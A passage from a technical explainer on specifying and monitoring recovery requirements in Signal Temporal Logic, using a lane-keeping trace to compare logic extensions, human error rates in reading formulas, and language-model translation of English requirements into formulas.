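where ∃ means "there is". On the lane trace, d is 0.4 just before the first departure, and it is next between 0.36 and 0.44 at t = 9, seven seconds after the car left. Before the second departure d is 0.5, and the car returns to that level after five seconds. The result depends on what counts as "before". The car was already drifting at t = 1, and if we take the value of 0.6 at t = 0 instead, the first return takes eight seconds.

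The monitor of Chalupa and colleagues handles formulas whose time variables have bounded ranges. It first shifts each formula into the past. It then joins the samples with straight lines and describes each piece by linear inequalities. To evaluate "there is a c", it maximizes the robustness over c. The maximum on a straight piece lies at one end, so the monitor only compares the ends.

Their introduction mentions a return to the pre-disturbance value, but the formula they work through is weaker:

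∃r ∃c ∈ [0,10] ∀h ∈ [0,8] : |f(t + c + h) − r| ≤ 0.5

The formula requires the signal f to settle near *some* level r and stay there for 8 time units (∀ means "for all"). A heating system that settled ten degrees too cold would satisfy it. The verdict for a disturbance at time t comes 18 time units later.

They measured the average time to process each new segment of signal in two simulations:

| System | Requirement | Time per segment | Interval between samples |
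|---|---|---|---|
| drone | limit on velocity | 0.002 s | 0.1 s |
| drone | limit on change of velocity | 0.005 s | 0.1 s |
| drone | distance from obstacles | 0.014 s | 0.1 s |
| F-16 | limits on altitude | 0.002 s | 0.033 s |
| F-16 | limits on airspeed | 0.002 s | 0.033 s |
| F-16 | altitude recovery | 0.210 s | 0.033 s |

The monitor keeps up with the drone even when it checks all three requirements together, which takes 0.021 seconds. It does not keep up with the F-16's recovery requirement, which takes more than six times the sampling interval to check. Chalupa and colleagues consider this too slow for control but fast enough for warnings. In continuous operation, however, the delay would keep growing. Each simulated flight lasts 33 seconds and takes about 210 seconds to process.

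The recovery requirement is that an aircraft below 500 metres must, within 10 seconds, begin a 10-second stretch at 700 metres or higher. It compares altitude only with constants, so plain STL can state it too, and an STL monitor would be far faster. Of the six requirements, only the drone's limit on change of velocity compares one signal at two instants. The tests therefore do not measure the monitor's speed on a requirement that a signal return to an earlier level.

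### Freezing a value

A smaller extension adds an operator that stores the current value for later comparison. Writing d₀ for the stored value, the lane requirement is

G ( φ → freeze d₀ . ( F[1,1] ¬φ → F[1,11] |d − d₀| ≤ 0.1 · d₀ ) )

If the car is inside now and outside at the next sample, it must return to the stored level within ten seconds of leaving.

The lane requirement needs only one stored value, but *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) gives examples that need two, such as a signal that must settle within 20% of the average of its values at two earlier events. For formulas with two nested stored values, the paper's offline monitor takes about 3 minutes to give a verdict on 10,000 samples and about 17 minutes to compute the robustness. With three, a verdict on 1,000 samples takes 22 minutes. The running time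 rises so quickly because each stored value could come from any sample. An earlier algorithm took over an hour for 100 samples with only one stored value.

First-order logic is more expressive than the freeze operator and can also compare durations, for example by requiring one signal's rise time to be within 10% of another's.

### Requirements on many runs

"The car recovers in 99% of runs" describes a set of runs, and no formula about one signal can state it. A system satisfies such a formula if every run it can produce satisfies it. For a car that recovers in 99% of runs to satisfy the formula, the failed 1% would have to satisfy it too. A car that produced only those failed runs would then also satisfy the formula.

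The same argument applies to "similar disturbances lead to similar recoveries". Suppose one car always recovers one second after a certain gust, and another always takes six seconds. Each car is consistent, so a formula for this requirement would have to be true of both cars' runs. It would then also be true of every run of a car that sometimes takes one second and sometimes six after the same gust.

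Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a probability operator that can refer to one run or several. A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of runs rather than on each run alone. With P for probability and subscripts for the runs, the first requirement becomes

P₁ ( G[0,7] ( ¬φ₁ → R(6,2)(φ₁) ) ) ≥ 0.99

For two runs, they limit the difference between the times at which each first reaches a desired region. Applied to two cars that leave their lanes at time 0, with a limit of one second, their formula is

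P₁,₂ ( (¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) U ( (φ₁ ∧ F[0,1] φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ F[0,1] φ₁) ) ) ≥ 0.99

Both cars are outside until one returns, and the other follows within a second.

A program can check these formulas by sampling runs and counting successes. Wang and colleagues use an exact binomial calculation, under which 459 runs without a failure support "recovers in at least 99% of runs" with 99% confidence. If one run fails, the required total rises to 662. This confidence holds only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Their algorithm instead tests after every batch and stops at the first sufficient result, which raises the chance of a wrong conclusion above the stated level.

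The two-run formula compares random pairs of runs, whether or not their disturbances were similar. HyperSTL has the quantifiers "for all runs" and "there is a run", so an engineer can require that any two runs whose recorded gusts always differ by less than a set amount have recovery times that differ by at most one second. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses HyperSTL for planning.

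A monitor can refute this requirement with a single pair of runs, but it has to compare each new run with every earlier one. For 1,000 runs, that makes 499,500 comparisons. Requirements that combine "for every" with "there is" are harder to monitor, such as "for every run with a gust, there is a run with the same gust in which the car recovers sooner". A log can't refute this requirement, because a later run may show the faster recovery, and can't confirm it, because a later run may contain a new gust. According to *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), such requirements are generally not monitorable without further knowledge of the system. The paper proposes supplying that knowledge as a generator that covers all possible runs.

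*On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) notes that a HyperSTL model checker, which checks a model instead of a log, is very difficult to implement, especially for systems modelled in proprietary tools such as Simulink. Earlier HyperSTL checkers handled only finite lists of signals, but Zhao and colleagues search all the runs of a discrete-time model. They propose a plan, look for a run that refutes it, and plan again with that run as a constraint.

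### Why the car came back

Between t = 4 and t = 5 on the lane trace, the car moves 0.4 metres inwards and returns to its lane. In one drive, steering contributes 0.3 metres of this and the wind 0.1, so without the wind the car would have been 0.2 metres inside the lane at t = 5. In another, steering contributes 0.05 metres and the wind 0.35, so without the wind the car would still have been 0.05 metres outside. The values of d are identical in the two drives, so every formula about d has the same truth value for both.

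Recording the steering angle lets a formula require the car to steer inwards within a second of leaving, but both cars do that. Boufaied and colleagues call the two halves of a response requirement "cause" and "effect", but their formulas specify only that one event follows another within a time limit. The causation monitors described earlier don't help either, because they identify the samples that make a formula false rather than the forces that moved the car.

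Whether the wind was necessary for recovery depends on a run that never took place, with no wind but everything else the same. An engineer can simulate that run and evaluate the ordinary recovery formula on it. The simulation must include the controller, which might steer harder without help from the wind.

Whether steering caused the recovery also depends on whether "caused" means that it was necessary or that it was sufficient. Suppose steering and wind each contribute 0.2 metres. Removing either one leaves the car 0.1 metres inside the boundary, so each was sufficient and neither was necessary. For safety, the run without the wind matters more, because the car can't count on a helpful gust next time. That run covers only one situation, unlike a bound on the largest disturbance the car can tolerate.

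### The case for plain STL

Plain STL can often do the same job if another program prepares the data:

| Requirement | Extension and its price | Alternative with plain STL |
|---|---|---|
| total time outside | cumulative operator; cheap, but stores the whole window | count the seconds outside and limit the count |
| return to an earlier value | freeze operator or first-order logic; minutes per recording or a slow online monitor | store the earlier value as an extra signal |
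| 99% of runs | probability operator; hundreds of runs | evaluate each run and count the successes |
| similar recoveries | HyperSTL; comparison of every pair | list the recovery times and compare them |

The count can be more informative than the cumulative operator. With a limit of five seconds, the lane trace is one second under the limit and the second drive is two seconds over. The operator's robustness values, 0.3 and −0.1 metres, don't show these margins. For percentages, the alternative needs as many runs but works with any existing STL monitor.

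Perhaps few requirements need more than plain STL. Of the 41 satellite requirements that Boufaied and colleagues classified, only four involve a spike, an oscillation or a steady decrease, which plain STL can't express or can express only under extra assumptions. None of the 41 limits a total time, sets a probability or compares runs.

The alternatives are harder to read because part of the requirement moves into code. A reader who sees "count ≤ 5" has to find out whether the count covers the last minute or the whole drive. Code that stores an earlier value also needs a rule for overlapping disturbances. On the lane trace, the second departure comes before the car has returned to its first reference level of 0.4, so a program that stores only one value would overwrite 0.4 with 0.5. The freeze operator avoids this by keeping a separate value for each departure.

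The cumulative operator is the easiest extension to justify because it adds little computation and closely matches the wording of standards that limit totals. First-order logic is worth the extra computation mainly offline, for requirements that compare durations or levels unknown in advance. Plain STL with a few prepared signals is currently the better choice for an online recovery alarm.

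## Writing the right formula

A monitor checks the formula it receives, whatever the author meant by it. Take the sentence "if the car leaves its lane, it is back within six seconds and then stays in it for three". An engineer could plausibly turn it into any of these formulas:

| Formula | Lane trace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G[0,7] ( ¬φ → R(6,3)(φ) ) | false | the first return lasts only two seconds |
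| G[0,7] ( ¬φ → F[0,6] G[0,3) φ ) | true | a later return also counts |
| ¬φ → R(6,3)(φ) | true | without "always", the formula applies only at t = 0, when the car is in its lane |

The sentence is ambiguous about whether the first return has to last, so R and the stabilization formula are both defensible. Leaving out "always" is a mistake, but the monitor still reports success. Specialists make such mistakes too. Chen and colleagues, for example, misread "always R", a formula they had proposed.

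### How well people check formulas

Researchers often say temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but their own authors. They therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, most of whom knew little about formal methods (the use of logic to specify and check systems).

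Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. An STL specification restricted the plans that the blue team could follow. Participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification but loses.

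Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety review, accepting an invalid specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the accepted specification permits failure.

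People who knew formal methods scored higher, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). They were also very confident, whether their answers were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but Siu and colleagues detected no effect of a specification's format, length or nesting on accuracy.

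These results are weak evidence about experienced engineers. Only 13 participants rated their knowledge of formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the task was new to everyone. Participants earned more for correct answers, but approving a dangerous specification reduced their pay no more than any other mistake. None of the cases concerned recovery. An experiment of this size can fail to detect a moderate effect of format, so English text may help somewhat after all.

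Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between valid and invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning plans that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing plan that satisfied it before calling it invalid.

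| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| no examples required | 62% | 20 min |
| examples required | 66% | 36 min |
| examples required and checked by a program | 67% | 40 min |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but with about fifteen people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification had often drawn plans that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to find winning plans, but finding three doesn't show that every plan wins.

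### "Eventually", "until" and a missing "always"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied which mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL), which lacks STL's time intervals. Their participants were students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
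|---|---|---|---|
| translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was thus about twice as error-prone as reading them. Several of the errors would change the meaning of a recovery requirement.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For lane keeping, this error produces ¬φ → R(6,3)(φ), and any car that starts inside its lane satisfies that formula.

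Some participants, including researchers, took "eventually" to mean "at the first opportunity". One, asked to specify that a red light is on in exactly one state, wrote "eventually, the light is red and is never red afterwards", which also allows any number of earlier flashes. An engineer who made the same mistake would take F[0,6] G[0,3) φ to describe the car's first return, which is what R expresses, and would be surprised when the lane trace satisfied the formula at t = 2.

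Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 later ones thought that "x until y" could hold even if y never happened. Under this reading, a car that stayed outside its lane forever would satisfy the recovery formula. The explicit deadline in STL may make this misreading less likely, but the study did not test time bounds. Another group believed that x has to become false when y becomes true. This mistake does not affect the recovery formula, because ¬φ becomes false when φ becomes true.

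Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of the study in which participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. They again found signs of a bias towards "yes", with violations harder to recognize than successes.

The students all came from one university and had no tool for testing their formulas. Greenman and colleagues point out that such a tool would not catch every misconception, because a system and its specification can be wrong in the same way.

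### Choosing α, β and the threshold

A formula with the right structure still needs the right numbers. Physics often gives a range for the deadline α. Suppose the car can move inwards by at most 0.4 metres per second, as in the prediction example, and the hard limit is 1 metre over the line. From that limit, the car needs at least 2.5 seconds to return, which rounds up to three seconds at one sample per second, so it could not meet a shorter deadline.

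Oncoming traffic determines the upper limit on α. If a driver can see an oncoming car 200 metres away and both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the cars meet after four seconds. The car that left its lane must be back before then, so α = 3 is the only whole number left, and the six seconds used for the lane trace would be too long. With 150 metres of visibility, no deadline would work, and the engineer would have to lower the speed or tighten the hard limit.

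The hold β depends on which false recoveries it has to exclude. If an overcorrecting car swings back and forth across the line and spends two seconds inside each time, β must be at least 3.

Standards and regulations supply other numbers, such as the limits on excess voltage in the IEEE standard for generators. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) writes critical driving scenarios from an international standard in STL. It takes the safety distance from RSS, a physical model that uses the cars' speeds, reaction time and braking to compute how much distance a car needs.

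Engineers can also take the numbers from recorded runs. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists methods that learn whole STL formulas, or only their thresholds, from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. On the lane trace, the strictest values for which G[0,7] ( ¬φ → R(α,β)(φ) ) holds are α = 3 and β = 2. In the second drive from the comparison of total time outside the lane, the car once took four seconds to return, so adding that drive raises the strictest α to 4. Because including a worse drive loosens the requirement, someone has to decide which runs are acceptable before a program learns from them.

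The three numbers also affect one another. Here is the same formula on the lane trace with α = 6 and three versions of the threshold for being "in the lane":

| φ | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0.3 | true | false |
| d ≥ 0 | true | false |
| d ≥ −0.1 | true | true |

With d ≥ 0, the first return lasts two seconds, which is enough for β = 2 but not for β = 3. If the requirement tolerates 10 centimetres over the line, the samples at t = 4 and t = 7 count as inside, so the car returns at t = 4 and stays inside until the recording ends.

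If a customer asks for a three-second hold and the supplier's controller achieves only two, they could agree on β = 2, move the threshold by 10 centimetres or improve the controller. Either of the first two options would make the lane trace pass without changing how the car drives. A specification should therefore record the reason for each number, so that a later reader can tell a safety limit from a compromise.

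### Translation from English

Many engineers would rather write English and let a program produce the formula. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, to translate in steps. The model reasons about the sentence and calls simple tools to convert durations and units, evaluate arithmetic and compute time differences. It then builds the formula as a tree. For example, a requirement to be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes

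F[0,1800] ( altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89 )

with times in seconds, altitude in metres and speed in metres per second. During training, the model earned rewards for correct intermediate steps as well as for correct formulas, but it could earn only half the reward for a step if the final formula was wrong.

Ye and colleagues also built a benchmark, STL-Bench, with 28,880 pairs of requirements and formulas in English and Chinese. A template first fixed each formula, and a language model then wrote a requirement to match. They tested their model on this benchmark and on about 200 requirements that people had written without templates. The table compares its accuracy with that of two general models:

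| Model | English, automatic check | English, human check | Written by people, automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |

ReasonSTL's large lead in the first column is mostly due to the automatic check, which rejects a formula that uses the name "rotational_speed" for a signal when the reference uses "rpm". Human judges accepted such differences in the 100 cases they looked at, and found the three models about equally accurate. All three got almost half of the requirements wrong. Stronger general models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what is now possible.

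Accuracy also varies greatly between benchmarks. On the older DeepSTL collection of English requirements, a version of ReasonSTL without tools reached 81%. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given twenty examples, mistranslated 48% of the instructions in another benchmark, while a much older model trained for that benchmark mistranslated about 2%. A program that does well on familiar kinds of sentences may do much worse on an engineer's own requirements. The benchmarks' reference formulas are not fully reliable either. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions that appear with conflicting formulas, and Ye and colleagues found a reference formula in STL-Bench that allowed a robot arm 5 millimetres of error where the text allowed 5 centimetres.

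The most common error in 75 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 was inventing an event, which happened in 40% of them. For example, the model translated "if the current surges past 75 amperes" as a trigger at the moment the current rises above 75, although the reference required the response whenever the current was above 75. About 35% of the answers had errors in numbers or units, about 35% had errors in signal names, and some had more than one kind of error.

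ReasonSTL itself made a mistake that matters for recovery. The requirement was that an antenna's pitch stay below 1.2 degrees during a 120-second manoeuvre and, whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees, fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The model closed a bracket too early, which left the recovery part outside "always". The same slip on the lane trace, with a two-second deadline, looks like this:

| Formula | Lane trace |
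|---|---|
| G[0,10] ( d ≥ −1 ∧ ( ¬φ → F[0,2] φ ) ) | false |
| G[0,10] ( d ≥ −1 ) ∧ ( ¬φ → F[0,2] φ ) | true |

The correct formula detects the missed deadline at t = 4, but the faulty one checks the deadline only for a departure at t = 0. Ye and colleagues recommend using their program to draft formulas for an expert to review. They consider it too inaccurate for unsupervised use in safety-critical systems.

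### Fluent English and wrong formulas

An engineer who cannot read the formula may not catch an error by asking a language model to translate it back into English. The sentence "whenever the car is outside its lane, it returns within six seconds and stays for three" naturally describes both the recovery formula and the stabilization formula, so an engineer who meant one and received the other would find nothing wrong with the translation.

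Language models have trouble with this check as well. Wang and colleagues had one model translate formulas back into English and another compare the result with the original instruction. The resulting score ranked a wrong STL translation as more suspicious than a correct one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a measure of how far repeated translations agreed raised this to 71%. Even when the repeated translations agreed, 37.5% were wrong.

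Wang and colleagues therefore allow the program to return no answer. They calibrate a threshold so that, on average, it accepts a wrong formula for no more than a chosen share of all instructions. With a limit of 10%, it accepted about 35% of the STL translations. As with the guarantees for predictive monitors, this limit covers all cases, not only the accepted ones, so as many as 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong.

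None of these experiments directly tests whether fluent English makes people less likely to notice a wrong formula. The bias towards "valid" makes this plausible, as does the preference for English text, which brought no detectable gain in accuracy. Siu and colleagues didn't find that English text made people less accurate, but their text was a stiff, line-by-line rendering of each formula, unlike the smooth paraphrase a language model would write. A direct test would show people the same faulty formulas with and without such a paraphrase and count the errors they catch. Until someone runs that test, a paraphrase that sounds right is weak evidence that the formula is right.

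### Questions about example traces

An author can often judge whether a drive is acceptable even without being able to judge a formula. The lane trace distinguishes the two readings of the opening sentence, so one could ask the author, "The car came back after three seconds, left again two seconds later, and was back for good after one more second. Is that acceptable?" An answer of yes rules out the recovery formula, and an answer of no rules out the stabilization formula.

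Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate such questions for LTL on finite traces. Their program works as follows:

1. List every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the traces the author has labelled so far.
2. Take the current best guess and a rival, and search for a trace on which they disagree.
3. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent, so discard the rival without asking anything.
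4. Otherwise, ask the author whether the trace is acceptable, and delete every formula that disagrees with the answer.

In tests, the program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every competing formula. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions to find the target among up to 5.1 million candidates.

The tests used a simulated author that never made a mistake. One wrong answer from a person would delete the right formula. The guarantee also requires a finite list of candidates, such as whole-second values of α and β up to some maximum. A threshold that can be any real number doesn't meet this requirement.

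In this approach, a program chooses the examples and can search for awkward cases. Participants in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues drew their own examples and often found only successes. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people traces that satisfy a formula with very little robustness, but they have not tested this.

The STL Debugger tool shows example signals for a formula so that users can compare them with what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* reports that its authors used the tool to correct their own formulas and found it useful even with a background in logic. This is encouraging, but it is one team's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

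### Automatic checks and templates

A solver can test a formula without a description of what the author intended. It searches for a trace that satisfies the formula, and if it can prove that none exists, the formula is contradictory. It also searches for a trace that violates the formula, and if it can prove that none exists, the formula is trivial. Finally, it searches for a trace in which the trigger fires and the formula is satisfied. If it can prove that none exists, the formula can be satisfied only vacuously.

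These checks are worth running, but many wrong formulas pass them. The formula ¬φ → R(6,3)(φ), which is missing an "always", passes all three. A car that starts outside its lane and returns for good satisfies it, and a car that starts outside and stays there violates it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86.2% of its program's LTL translations were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula, so at least 58% passed the checks and were still wrong.

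It is also easy to misjudge by eye whether a formula can be satisfied, which a solver can check. Several students wrote "always red, until not red". By the usual definition of "until", this formula is true whenever the light is off at the start, because "not red" already holds. Greenman and colleagues, however, call it unsatisfiable.

Counting how often the trigger fires on a recording can expose errors that a solver misses. On the lane trace, the count would be 0 for the formula without "always" and 4 for the correct one.

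Templates prevent some structural mistakes. In the template G[0,T] ( ¬φ → R(α,β)(φ) ), the writer fills in only φ, T, α and β, so they cannot forget "always" or misplace a bracket. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the same idea to translate instructions into LTL. Their program answers a fixed list of questions about an instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and inserts the answers into ready-made formulas, so the output is always well-formed. In a test with instructions for a mine rover, the most accurate language model trained for the task made 3.6 times as many errors as their method.

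A template can't express a requirement that its designer did not foresee, and someone writing a specification can still pick the wrong template. For recovery, the list of templates would need at least the recovery formula and the stabilization formula, each with an example trace on which the two formulas give different verdicts. For a three-second hold, the lane trace can serve as the example for both.
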